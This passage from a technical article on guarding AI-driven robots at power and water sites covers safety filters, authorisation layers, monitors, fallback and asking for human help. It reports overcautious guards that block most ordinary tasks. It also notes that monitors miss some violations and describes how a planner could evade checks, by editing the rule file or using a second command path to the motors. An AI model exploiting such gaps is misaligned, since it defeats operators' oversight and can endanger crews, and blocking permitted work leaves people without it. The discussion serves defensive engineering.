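If the model keeps commanding 0.8 metres per second, the arm moves at the speed limit instead, and the remaining distance $h$ shrinks as $0.6\,e^{-0.5t}$. It is 0.22 metres after two seconds and 0.06 metres after 4.6 seconds, and it never reaches zero.

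A real arm moves in several directions at once, so the filter solves a small optimisation problem at each step:

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{model}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h} \ge -\alpha(h)$$

The filter finds the permitted command $u$ closest to the model's command. It leaves movement parallel to the conductor unchanged and cuts only the part that brings the arm closer to the conductor.

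The guarantee depends on the motors following the commanded speed closely. That is easy in this example, because an arm slowing from 0.3 metres per second needs to decelerate at only 0.15 metres per second squared. A steeper rule lets the arm work faster near the hazard but requires harder braking. With $v \le 10h$, which some experiments use, an arm five centimetres from the limit may move at 0.5 metres per second and must then decelerate at 5 metres per second squared.

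The filter must also recalculate often. The four-legged robot described earlier used plans two seconds long. If a filter checked the arm only at the start of each plan, the arm could move at 0.3 metres per second for the full two seconds, cover 0.6 metres and reach the limit.

### When the measured distance is wrong

Now suppose the camera overstates the distance by 0.4 metres. The arm is 0.2 metres beyond the minimum approach distance, so its speed limit should be 0.1 metres per second. The filter receives a distance of 0.6 metres and still allows 0.3 metres per second, three times the correct limit.

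If the error persists, the arm crosses the true limit after about 0.8 seconds and eventually stops almost 0.4 metres past it. No alarm sounds, because the filter's calculated margin stays positive. Barak Or's *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026) uses the term "silent failure" for such cases, in which a system keeps operating normally on a false picture of its surroundings.

Engineers can protect against this by allowing only commands that would be safe at every distance consistent with the measurement. If the error never exceeds 0.4 metres, the rule becomes $v \le 0.5(h - 0.4)$, and the filter allows 0.1 metres per second at a measured 0.6 metres. When the measurement is correct, however, the arm stops 0.4 metres farther away than it needs to, so it cannot do a job 0.25 metres beyond the minimum approach distance. A sensor with a maximum error of five centimetres would make that job possible.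 Better sensors can therefore let a robot do more without any change to its AI model.

### Stopping distances, geofences and force limits

Many limits need less mathematics than a barrier function. For a mobile robot in a warehouse aisle, Or calculates the clear distance it needs ahead:

$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} + d_{\text{margin}}$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $\tau$ the delay before braking starts, and $a$ the braking deceleration. At 1.2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, braking of 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres, the robot needs 0.30 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.95 metres. If a pallet hides part of the aisle and the robot can rely on only 0.8 metres of clear space, the filter must stop it or slow it to about 1.04 metres per second, at which the formula gives 0.8 metres.

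The figures in the formula can go out of date, as distance measurements can. If water on the floor halves the braking, the robot travels 1.2 metres before it stops, not counting the margin. A filter still set for dry concrete would let it drive at full speed towards an obstacle 0.95 metres away.

A geofence is a boundary on a map that the robot may not cross. A filter can treat it like the conductor, with $h$ as the distance to the boundary. The geofence depends on an accurate estimate of the robot's position. Feng and colleagues note in their survey of embodied AI that attackers can corrupt this estimate by transmitting false GPS signals. The robot could then leave the permitted area while its map shows it inside.

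Speed limits reduce the harm from a collision as well as its likelihood, because the energy of a moving arm grows with the square of its speed. A part with an effective mass of 10 kilograms carries 5 joules at 1 metre per second and 1.25 joules at half that speed. For robots that work beside people, ISO/TS 15066 lists how much force, pressure and energy the human body can tolerate. A force limit acts only after contact. This is suitable for a delivery robot that might bump into a nurse, but it does not protect against a live conductor, because the current may jump before the arm touches anything.

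### Interlocks and non-AI safety functions

A hard-wired interlock is an electrical circuit that cuts the power when a required condition fails. For example, a switch on a substation gate might disconnect a robot's motors whenever someone opens the gate. The robot's AI model cannot override the interlock because the circuit does not depend on software. An interlock cannot make fine corrections, so it usually serves as the last protection behind a filter.

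The best-known guidance on combining AI with such protection is ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India has adopted word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It is a technical report, so it offers advice and sets no requirements. It classifies AI by its role in relation to a safety function, such as an emergency stop:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
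|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and able to make automated decisions |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but without automated decisions, as in diagnostics |
| B1 and B2 | Used only while engineers develop the system, with or without automated decisions in the result |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often it has to act |
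| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because engineers have separated the two |

A second scale classifies the technology by how fully engineers can check it with established methods. Ordinary code is usually in Class I. Deep neural networks tend to be in Class II, which needs extra methods, or Class III, for which the report identifies no adequate methods. At level D, established methods are enough for any class. An operator can therefore use a robot model that nobody can fully verify, as long as conventional equipment provides the protection and the model cannot interfere with it.

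For the protective parts, TR 5469 lists three options, which engineers can use alone or together:

- a backup without AI, which may be another controller or simply switching off the power
- a supervisory function that keeps the AI's commands within a safe range
- several AI components whose outputs the system compares or combines

The report also explains that a fixed cap on commands is a poor limit for moving machinery because a machine takes time to respond, so a command that is harmless at one speed may be dangerous at another. It recommends barrier functions for such cases, with a conventional controller ready to take over, because a barrier alone does not steer the machine back to safety.

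Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin applied the classification to ships that take on compressed hydrogen as fuel. In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), their AI system estimates the size of a leak from early sensor readings and forecasts how the gas will spread, so that operators can act promptly. A separate emergency shutdown system, which uses no AI, closes the valves when hydrogen reaches the concentration at which it can burn. The researchers place the AI at level D because a wrong forecast does not affect the shutdown. They tested the forecasts on leaks in a rectangular channel because no public data exist for the ship compartments where the system would be used.

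A robot model behind a safety filter arguably belongs at level C. In Agarwal's experiments the filter corrected about a quarter of all control steps, so the model had a large effect on how often it had to act. IEC 61508 treats a protective function as high-demand if it has to act more than once a year. Engineers who rely on a filter that acts several times a second need correspondingly strong evidence that it works.

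ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, technical specification TS 22440. Part 1 will set requirements, including some for non-AI safety functions that protect a system using AI, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN. The comment period on ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, a collection of examples, closed on 11 April 2026. Flehmig and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that the specification was still under development and that no standard on the subject existed.

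### Safety filters around vision-language-action models

Several groups have built filters around vision-language-action models since late 2025, and most have tested them on SafeLIBERO, which *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced. In this test, a simulated arm does tabletop jobs, such as putting a bowl on a cabinet, with an obstacle near the target or in the way. The test has 32 scenes and 1,600 attempts. The model under test is usually π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence.

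Hu and colleagues' filter, AEGIS, works in four stages. A model that handles both images and text identifies the most dangerous obstacle, and a detector finds that object in the camera image. The software then uses depth measurements to locate the object and encloses it in the smallest ellipsoid that fits. Finally, a barrier function keeps a second ellipsoid, drawn around the gripper, from touching the first.

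The other two filters protect more of the robot. Agarwal's covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and tracks a moving obstacle in the camera images. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole arm and whatever it is holding. It turns depth images into a map of occupied space, then solves Poisson's equation to obtain an $h$ that is zero on every obstacle's surface and positive in free space. Covering the held object matters on a power site, where a metal tool extends the arm's conducting parts toward the line.

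| Filter | Obstacles | Collisions without and with the filter | Task success without and with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Still | 82.9% and 31.1% | 57.8% and 67.5% |
| Agarwal | Still | 83.4% and 27.0% | 60.0% and 60.3% |
| Agarwal | Mostly moving | 65.6% and 27.3% | 62.9% and 61.4% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Still | 76.9% and 8.8% | Higher with the filter (no figures given here) |

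All three filters prevented most collisions. The remaining collision rates are far too high for work near live equipment, but the scenes deliberately put obstacles in the robot's way. Agarwal also counts an obstacle that moves by one millimetre as a collision. In Agarwal's tests with moving obstacles, the arm touched the obstacle in 13.2% of attempts with the filter, down from 53.9% without it. The filters are also fast enough for real-time use. Agarwal's takes about 2 milliseconds per step on a laptop processor.

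The average success rate doesn't show that the filter makes some tasks harder to finish. Hu and colleagues found that the filter helped on short jobs, partly because an unfiltered arm often knocked over an obstacle that then hid the target. On long jobs, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3% because the filter pushed the arm into positions that were rare in the model's training data, and the model then behaved erratically. In Agarwal's tests with still obstacles, the share of attempts in which the arm avoided the obstacle but failed to finish rose from 1.5% to 21.9%.

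On a real arm, the same filter reduced the number of attempts in which the arm touched an obstacle from 11 to 3 out of 16, but completed jobs also fell from 13 to 11. Sixteen attempts are too few to measure either effect precisely. Part of the difficulty is that the model receives no information about the filter's corrections until it makes its next plan. Agarwal suggests feeding the corrections back to the model.

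Hu and colleagues proved that their gripper cannot hit the obstacle if the software identifies the obstacle correctly and the ellipsoids fully enclose both the gripper and the obstacle. Most of the remaining collisions happened when these conditions failed because the software misidentified the object, misjudged its position or discarded measurements of its edges. Others involved parts of the arm that the filter did not cover. Wilkinson and colleagues' guarantee similarly depends on the sensors never understating an obstacle's size.

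Agarwal found that the filter kept 92% of its benefit when the obstacle's estimated position was shifted by 25 millimetres, and 73% when it was shifted by 50 millimetres. When the obstacle itself moved 50 millimetres and the filter kept using the old position, only 28% of the benefit remained. In the condition where the obstacle moved furthest, collisions occurred in 18.4% of attempts even with exact shapes and positions, compared with 22.4% with the camera-based system. The filter does not cover the elbow or upper arm, and it only approximates how the other parts will move.

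Safety filters that learn their rules from data also depend on perception. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), filters given the true positions of obstacles were more reliable than filters working from images, which still had high collision rates on grasping and wiping tasks.

In all of these image-based systems, the final calculation may be conventional, but neural networks supply its inputs. Those networks are therefore part of the safety function, which puts them at level A1 in TR 5469's classification, where assurance is hardest. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) goes further and locates obstacles from the internal attention of the same model that the filter is supposed to check. This makes the filter easy to add to an existing robot, but the filter may miss an obstacle that the model overlooks.

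Busbars and cabinets rarely move, so engineers can survey them once, and a filter can then calculate the arm's distance from them using its joint angles and the known position of its base, without a neural network. This filter would not detect a temporary earthing cable or a ladder that a crew left behind, and such objects are hard to recognise in an image with conventional software. A site can use the survey for its fixed conductors, with the strictest guarantee, and camera-based filtering for everything else.

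### Missing limits and frozen robots

A filter enforces only the limits that someone wrote down and the sensors can measure. Cameras do not show whether a wire is live, so a filter based on images alone will treat live and dead wires alike. A filter that only prevents collisions will not stop a robot from opening the wrong valve. The authorisation layer decides whether the robot may open that valve.

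A limit that protects the wrong object is as dangerous as a missing one. In one condition, the image-and-text model gave the obstacle a plausible but incorrect name in 6 of Agarwal's 624 attempts, and the filter protected a different object. The overall collision rate was the same as with the correct names, so the problem did not show up in the average.

Limits can also be too tight. Suppose an arm works between two conductors, and 0.6 metres of space lies outside both minimum approach distances. A margin of 0.1 metres on each side leaves the arm 0.4 metres to work in. A poor camera needs a margin of 0.4 metres on each side, so the margins overlap and the filter has no command that satisfies both limits, wherever the arm is.

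Designers have to decide in advance what happens then. Agarwal's research version sends the model's original command to the motors, which keeps an experiment going but would remove the protection near a live conductor when the arm most needs it. Feng, Zhang and Bansal fall back on the safest movement their software can find. Switching off the power is simpler, but it only works if the robot can safely lose power where it is.

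A robot that freezes can do harm, for example by blocking the only path to a breaker or leaving open the valve it was sent to close. Protection systems can also spread a failure, as they did in the Iberian blackout. Flehmig and colleagues describe the hydrogen shutdown as costly and disruptive, so they want a forecast that lets operators act before it triggers. A robot can similarly slow down or ask for help well before it reaches a hard limit.

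Tight limits can also shift risk from the machine to people. If a cautious filter leaves one job in five unfinished, as in some of the simulated tests, a line crew may have to finish those jobs by hand beside the same conductor. An engineer who widens the margin to protect the equipment should account for the risk to the crew.

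## Checking each action against permissions and rules

A safety filter can keep a robot's arm off a live conductor, but it will let the arm close any valve it can reach without a collision. Whether closing the valve is acceptable depends on facts that a distance sensor cannot measure, such as which buildings the valve supplies and whether a repair crew is working downstream. The authorisation layer, which is software outside the AI model, uses these facts to check whether a given robot may do a given task at a particular place and time.

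### From request to record

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a layer in detail. In its design, a planning model proposes actions, a library of skills defines what the robot can do, and the authorisation layer determines which skill may run now. Each skill comes with a machine-readable declaration. The table shows the paper's example beside an illustrative one for the waterworks robot.

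| Field | Grasping an object (Qin and colleagues) | Closing a valve (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Object, grasp position | Valve number, closing time |
| Conditions before starting | Object visible, arm ready | Valve label legible, pressure reading under a minute old |
| Expected result | Object secured | No flow downstream |
| Permission needed | Manipulation | Valve operation |
| Risk | Medium | High |
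| How to undo it | Release and retract | Reopen slowly |
| Where it may run | Simulation, or a real robot with a guard | Training rig, or live plant under site rules |

A request then passes through seven stages:

1. The planning model interprets the instruction and works out a goal.
2. It requests a skill with specific inputs, such as closing valve 14.
3. The layer makes two checks. Admission establishes that the skill exists, that the site has registered it for this environment and that the robot holds the necessary permission. The policy check then compares the particular request with the site's rules.
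4. The skill starts, with any limits from the policy check attached.
5. A monitor follows the work, including force, elapsed time, retries and people entering the area.
6. If something goes wrong, the layer can pause or stop the skill, undo it, or hand over to a person.
7. The layer records the request, each decision and the outcome, and the planning model chooses its next step.

The policy check has four possible results: allow, modify, deny and escalate. At the waterworks, the layer might allow the robot to close valve 14, which feeds a lawn sprinkler. It might modify a request for valve 17, on the main supply pipe, so that the valve closes over three minutes instead of 20 seconds, because shutting a large pipe quickly sends a damaging pressure wave along it. It would deny a request for valve 9 while a repair crew has it locked, and escalate a request for valve 22, which supplies the hospital.

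A site can require human approval for every request or only for escalated ones. It can also let people interrupt the robot, take direct control, or review the record afterwards.

The option to undo a skill has limits. Reopening a valve restores the flow but can stir up sediment in the pipe. Some actions, such as inspecting an area, have nothing to undo.

### Why the rules sit outside the model

Developers often put a robot's rules into the model's instructions or into the code of each skill. Qin and colleagues argue that such rules are hard to inspect and to adapt when the robot moves to a different site. If the hospital opens a new wing served by valve 31, a manager can add that valve to a list in the authorisation layer, and the change applies to the next request. Training a model to follow the same rule would take new examples, and engineers would then have to test whether it does.

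The same robot can also work under different rules in different places. Qin and colleagues call each set of rules an environment profile. A simulated robot might run at full speed, while a robot sharing a room with people needs approval for some actions. Keeping the rules separate from the plan and the skill also helps investigators work out which of them caused an error.

A skill's declaration is only a claim by its developer. *AEROS* (2026), which describes a related robot architecture, therefore does not treat a declaration as permission. The software that runs the skills applies the active policy, so it may let a skill read object positions but deny it access to the motors.

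Vision-language-action models fit this arrangement badly because they never request a named skill. Qin and colleagues suggest adding a planning model that requests skills, each of which may use a learned model internally. The check then covers the request but not every movement that follows, so a robot with permission to close valve 14 could still grip valve 15 beside it. The authorisation layer can reduce this risk by giving the safety filter a temporary boundary around valve 14.

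Checking actions against rules also requires current facts. In an example from Or, whose company works on such checks, a warehouse robot plans a shortcut using an outdated map. The instruction is harmless, the shortcut suits the task, and the motor controller accepts the speed, so the robot drives into an aisle that is no longer clear. At the waterworks, a valve register that predates the hospital's new wing would let the robot cut off water to part of the hospital without breaking any written rule.

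### What the simulation measured

Qin and colleagues tested their design in simulation, using an arm on a mobile base with six skills and four environment profiles. They ran 1,000 randomised trials for each condition. Half contained an unauthorised request, such as entering a forbidden zone. In the others, a fault appeared during the work, such as excessive force or a person coming too close.

They compared the full layer with five alternatives. Two were their own reconstructions of earlier systems: AutoRT, which screens proposed tasks against a written "robot constitution", and RoboGuard, which checks plans in two stages before the robot starts.

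| Method | Unauthorised requests intercepted | Violations detected during work | Unsafe continuation | Successful recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.4% |
| Fixed rules before starting | 59.5% | 0% | 100% | 46.0% |
| Checks inside each skill | 59.5% | 35.1% | 64.9% | 58.0% |
| AutoRT style | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 32.0% |
| RoboGuard style | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 38.3% |
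| Full authorisation layer | 96.2% | 61.3% | 22.2% | 90.7% |

"Unsafe continuation" means that the robot carried on after a change had made its task unsafe. The two earlier designs matched the full layer before the work began because all three used the same admission and policy checks in this simulation. Once it was under way, the two earlier designs detected nothing because they have no monitor. The comparison therefore supports checking during execution as well as before it, but doesn't show that one filter is better than another.

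The layer also refused no legitimate requests, but the simulation clearly separated permitted actions from forbidden ones. The researchers expect false refusals where the rules are less clear.

The detection rate of 61.3% is weak evidence of how well a real monitor would work, because the researchers chose the simulated monitor's probability of detecting a violation. They set it to 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, depending on the environment profile. The four profiles were equally likely, so the detection rate came out close to the average probability of 0.60.

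Despite that agreement, detection rates varied widely by type of violation. The monitor detected excessive force, excessive speed, too many retries and failed results 69% to 76% of the time, partly because a violation can last long enough for a second check. It detected people coming too close only 24.8% of the time, because three of the four profiles ignored that signal by design. A site that chose one of those profiles for a robot in a fenced yard would lose this protection whenever a maintenance crew entered.

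Qin and colleagues also repeated the test with every profile set to the same sensitivity, which they varied from 0 to 1. At 0, the monitor detected nothing, but unsafe continuation was 79.6% rather than 100%. Detection therefore accounts for most, but not all, of the fall from 100% to 22.2%.

The recovery rate stayed at 90% to 92% at every monitor sensitivity, including zero, so it did not depend on the monitor noticing the failure. A real robot has to notice a failure before it can recover. If noticing and recovering were independent, both would succeed about 56% of the time (0.613 × 0.907). Undoing an action worked in 53.3% of cases.

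The researchers also tested the human approval step, and the layer blocked every risky request that lacked approval. They simulated the person's answers with random draws, so the test did not measure how well a human operator would judge requests.

### Checking more than once

A monitor that misses a violation at first may catch it on the next check. If each check detects a violation with probability $s$, and the checks are independent, the chance of detecting it within $k$ checks is

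$$P = 1 - (1 - s)^k$$

With $s = 0.6$ and three checks, this gives $1 - 0.4^3 = 0.936$, which makes monitoring at 60% per check look much better than it did in the simulation.

Independence between checks is a strong assumption. It holds reasonably well if misses come from random sensor noise, but fails if the sensor cannot register the fault at all, as when a camera faces away from the gate. If the monitor always detects 60% of violations and can never detect the other 40%, it catches 60% on average no matter how many times it checks.

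Most monitors probably fall between these extremes. The middle row of the table assumes that a monitor cannot detect 20% of violations and detects each of the others with probability 0.75 per check.

| Monitor | 1 check | 3 checks | 10 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All misses are random | 0.600 | 0.936 | 0.9999 |
| Blind to 20% of violations | 0.600 | 0.788 | 0.800 |
| Blind to 40% of violations | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

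Testing each violation once cannot distinguish these monitors, because all three score 0.6. Engineers have to repeat the test on the same violation to see whether the misses persist. If the misses persist, a different kind of sensor will help more than faster checking. For example, a contact switch on the gate registers people whom the camera cannot see.

Repeating a check three times at ten checks per second takes about 0.3 seconds, and an arm moving at 0.3 metres per second travels nine centimetres in that time. That may be acceptable beside a valve but not beside a conductor, where the safety filter has to act before the checks finish.

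### Turning written rules into checks

The layer can apply only rules that software can evaluate, but most site rules are written as sentences in manuals and procedures. Recent systems use language models to translate these rules into a form the layer can apply, and they differ in when the translation happens.

*LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) translates laboratory safety rules in advance. A model turns a sentence such as "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite during operations" into a form with six fields: the type of rule, the substances, the actions it covers, the condition to check, the severity and the response. For this rule, the substances are hydrochloric acid and sodium hypochlorite, the actions are pouring, transferring and mixing, and the response is to block the action. Conventional software converts the form into a check that runs before the robot moves. The researchers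 trained the model on 812 examples derived from 203 rules.

In simulated laboratory tasks, the rate of unsafe events was 39.5% when an untrained version of the model translated the rules, 34.2% with simple text matching, and 23.8% with the full system. The trained system was fairly good at identifying which actions a rule covers, but its conditions matched the correct ones exactly in only 23.1% of cases.

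In a separate test of 70 unsafe scenarios, checks built from correct, hand-labelled rules caught 54, and checks built from automatically translated rules caught 41. Translation errors therefore account for 13 of the 29 scenarios that the automatic version missed. The other 16 involved hazards that the rule format could not express, such as a reaction that heats up as it proceeds, so even perfect translation would not have helped. A site has to check which of its hazards the format can express, as well as whether the software translates its rules correctly.

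*RoboSafe* (2025) describes a system that writes its checks while the robot is working. A second vision-language model, separate from the robot's planner, processes the scene and the proposed action, retrieves similar cases and writes short conditions in code. For "turn on the microwave", it might check whether there is a fork inside. Other conditions cover sequence, such as requiring the robot to turn off a stove within two steps of turning it on. An ordinary program then evaluates the conditions and, if one is violated, blocks the action or inserts a corrective one.

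The researchers tested this system on simulated household robots that received hazardous instructions. They compared it with AgentSpec, which applies rules written by people, and ThinkSafe, in which a model judges each action directly.

| Method | Hazardous instructions carried out | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 84.1% | 96.2% |
| AgentSpec | 66.2% | 91.2% |
| ThinkSafe | 7.6% | 24.1% |
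| RoboSafe | 4.8% | 89.0% |

ThinkSafe prevented most of the harm, but it also blocked most of the robot's work. RoboSafe blocked slightly more hazards and kept the robot useful. Fixed rules did poorly partly because the test used household hazards, which are varied and hard to list in advance. At a waterworks, engineers know every valve and can write a rule for each.

On longer tasks with safety requirements about order and timing, RoboSafe raised the share of safe plans from 10% to 36.7%, so nearly two-thirds of plans were still unsafe or incomplete. The evidence from physical robots is limited to two demonstrations, in which RoboSafe stopped an arm from swinging a knife and from dropping a wooden cube on a figure of a person.

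The timing of the translation determines whether anyone can inspect the rules. An engineer can read LabGuard's output before the robot starts and correct translation errors, which caused 13 of the misses in the test. RoboSafe generates its conditions moments before the action, so they can cover situations that no rule writer foresaw, but nobody has approved them. A site could use both by letting the run-time model only add restrictions to the advance rules. The model could then stop the robot unnecessarily, but it could not permit an action that the advance rules forbid.

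### Guidance for plant operators

The valves, breakers and pumps that a robot might touch usually have their own control computers. Engineers call these computers, and the devices they run, operational technology. In December 2025, CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and six other agencies, published voluntary guidance on using AI in such systems.

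The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. With passive uses, such as software that recommends when to service a generator, staff can review the recommendation through their usual process for approving changes. Active control needs more caution because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Where AI changes control logic, the agencies suggest using thresholds or readings from an alternative sensor to bring in a person.

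As a fail-safe, they recommend that every process using AI be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation. They also recommend that operators decide in advance what drop in performance triggers the change, and include the steps for bypassing the AI in their safety and incident procedures. This goes further than Qin and colleagues' default of halting all the robot's actions if the authorisation layer crashes. Halting stops the robot from doing damage, but a burst pipe joint will keep leaking unless something else can close the valve.

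However, organisations may not be able to operate manually for long. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) describes a SANS Institute survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. CISA and its partners warn that reliance on AI can erode the skills staff need for manual work. A plan to revert to manual control therefore requires regular practice and enough trained people.

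The agencies come closest to separating AI from safety systems when they write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because it is unreliable and can invent information. Under this advice, a waterworks could not rely on RoboSafe's run-time model as its last protection. A rule that LabGuard translates and an engineer approves is easier to defend, because the model is no longer involved when the plant relies on the check.

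The agencies also do not want AI systems to have permanent inbound connections to the plant. They prefer that the plant network send data out, and they ask operators to log AI decisions under a separate identity from those of people and ordinary machines. These measures suit analysis software, which can work on a copy of the data. The agencies describe language models as typically belonging in business networks, several levels above the valves and sensors, but a robot run by a vision-language-action model puts such a model beside that equipment.

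### Any second path to the motors

Qin and colleagues prove that no request can reach the robot without passing both checks, assuming the robot accepts commands only from the authorisation layer. The conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption, so the engineering work lies in ensuring that the robot rejects commands from any other source. The proof also doesn't show that the checks are correct. In one tally, 17 of 507 unauthorised requests passed both.

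A second path to the motors that bypasses the checking layer can greatly increase the number of unauthorised commands that get through. Suppose a robot's planner issues 1,000 unauthorised commands and the layer intercepts 96.2% of those it receives. If the layer receives all 1,000, 38 reach the motors. If 50 go through a maintenance connection instead, all 50 reach the motors, along with about 36 of the other 950. The total more than doubles to 86, although the layer still intercepts 96.2% of the commands it receives.

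Such paths can appear in the software itself. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) describes a design in which a runtime layer mediates every interaction between the planner and the robot's surroundings. In the code its developers released, however, the planner calls skills directly, and the layer only checks individual movements. If the arm comes within eight centimetres of a forbidden zone, the layer replaces the whole command with zeros. This is a useful physical limit, but no component checks whether the robot is allowed to use the skill.

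Other paths come from the site, such as a supplier's remote access for repairs or the leftover test cable that can also bypass a safety filter. Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* quotes Scott Reynolds, a former president of the International Society of Automation, on the remedy in the ISA/IEC 62443 standards. Engineers divide a plant's network into zones and allow only explicitly listed connections between them. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA and Partners Publish Zero Trust Guidance For OT Security* reports that US agencies recommend dividing networks into segments and routing remote access through a controlled intermediate computer.

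A planning model could also get around the checks by editing the rule file. If it can change the list of hospital valves, it can get the layer to approve actions that should be blocked, without bypassing the layer. CISA (2026) named privilege escalation, in which software gains rights that nobody meant to give it, among the risks when it announced newer joint guidance on AI agents. The robot's account should therefore have at most read access to the rules, and changing them should require a person with separate credentials.

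An operator can check whether any commands reach the motors without passing through the authorisation layer by comparing two logs. The authorisation layer already logs every command it releases, and the motor controllers can log every command they receive. Any command that appears only in the motor controllers' log came by another route. If the safety filter sits directly in front of the motors, it still enforces the physical limits on commands that bypass the permission check. The robot might close the wrong valve, but it would not touch the conductor on the way.

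Network controls alone cannot stop a robot from operating equipment, because the robot can do so physically. A plant may block all outside software from sending a "close" command to valve 22, but a robot can still turn the valve's handwheel with its gripper. The plant's control system may detect only that the flow has stopped. The site's rules for the robot therefore have to cover everything within its reach, including equipment that has no network connection.

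Some controls should still bypass the authorisation layer. Crew members need to be able to turn a handwheel without the software's permission, and the emergency stop needs to work even when the authorisation layer is down, because that is when people most need it. These controls are safe to keep as long as only people can use them and the emergency stop can halt the robot but never start it.

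## When the robot should ask a person

The authorisation layer escalates a request when a written rule requires it, as with the valve that supplies the hospital. But many uncertain situations match no rule. For example, an instruction may fit two valves equally well, or the gripper may slip on a wet handwheel. In these cases, the robot's software has to decide whether to continue or ask a person.

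### The cost of a question

The approval formula for a whole type of action also works for a single action. If the person always answers correctly, it becomes a simple rule, and the robot should ask when

$$p \times L > c$$

As before, $p$ is the chance of error and $L$ is the loss from it. The cost of interrupting someone, $c$, replaces the costs of delay and wrong refusals.

If an error costs 50,000 euros and interrupting an engineer for about 15 minutes costs 25 euros, the robot should ask whenever the chance of error exceeds 25 / 50,000 = 0.05%, or one in 2,000. If the engineer would correct only 60% of the errors, the threshold rises to 25 / (0.6 × 50,000) = 0.083%.

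Few robots can estimate their chance of error that precisely. To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 0.05%, engineers need about 6,000 attempts in a row without an error. That test covers only the average error rate, while the rule depends on the chance of error for the specific action the robot is considering.

Current vision-language-action models are also far from such rates. According to *SAFE* (2025), they succeed at 80–90% of attempts on tasks they were trained on and 30–60% on new ones. At a 10% failure rate, the expected loss in the example is 5,000 euros, 200 times the cost of a question, so the robot should always ask. A confidence estimate is more useful when errors are cheap. If a mistake costs 200 euros, the robot should ask when the risk of failure is above 12.5%, and even a rough estimate can separate a 5% risk from a 30% one.

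For this reason, many sites escalate by type of action and ignore the robot's stated confidence. For instance, a person approves every switching operation. Software can recognise the type of action as it comes up. *Assistron* (2026) describes a robot arm that reaches for objects by itself and hands over to a person with a joystick when it is about to grasp or release something. Because the arm may pass near things it never touches, the software checks both how close the arm is to an object and whether the model is about to open or close the gripper.

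A robot should ask a person only when the answer could help. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), a robot uses past interventions to learn when help is likely to be useful, taking into account whether its progress has stalled and how skilled the operator is. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) weighs the information a robot would gain from an action or question against the resources it would use.

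### Conformal prediction

Learned models do output a probability for each possible action, but those figures are often too high. Conformal prediction corrects for this by using past cases. It produces a set of actions that contains the right one at a rate the operator chooses. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, were the first to apply it to robots that plan with a language model. It works like this:

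1. Engineers collect past cases and label the right action in each.
2. For each case, they subtract the probability the model gave to the right action from 1. A high score means that the model considered the right action unlikely.
3. They sort the scores and choose a cutoff according to the success rate they want.
4. In a new case, the robot keeps every action whose probability is at least 1 minus the cutoff.
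5. If exactly one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks.

With 19 past cases and a target of 85%, the cutoff is the 17th lowest score, because (19 + 1) × 0.85 = 17. If that score is 0.70, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30 as an option. Suppose an operator tells it to close "the valve next to the pump". It might give a probability of 0.48 to valve 14, 0.36 to valve 15 and 0.16 to everything else. Both valves are above 0.30, so the robot asks which one to close. If valve 14 had a probability of 0.90, the robot would have closed it without asking.

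The method works because a new case from the same source as the old ones is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. In 17 of those places, its score is no higher than the cutoff, so the set contains the right action. This holds even if the model is inaccurate, but a worse model spreads its probabilities more widely, which makes the sets larger, so the robot asks a person more often.

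In Ren and colleagues' version, a language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option for anything not listed. They calibrated the method on 400 labelled cases. For tasks with several steps, they scored each past case by its least confident correct step, so the target covers the whole task. The table compares their method with a robot that never asks and with a simpler method that adds options in order of confidence until their combined confidence passes a fixed level.

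| Test on real robots | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food, target 75% | Conformal prediction | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Simpler method | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen tasks, target 85% | Conformal prediction | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

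Across the experiments, conformal prediction met its targets with 10–24% less help than the alternatives. When GPT-3.5, which was worse at this job, replaced the kitchen robot's language model, the robot still chose the right plan often enough to meet its target but asked for help in 86% of cases.

Even in these favourable conditions, the guarantee covers only the choice of plan and assumes that the robot can carry the plan out. This is why the kitchen robot ended up with the right plan in 87% of tasks but completed only 76%. The guarantee is also an average over all cases, so the robot can be wrong more often when it acts alone. The kitchen robot acted alone in 33% of tasks and ended up with a wrong plan in 13% of all tasks. If all of those errors occurred when it acted alone, 39% of its unaided choices were wrong.

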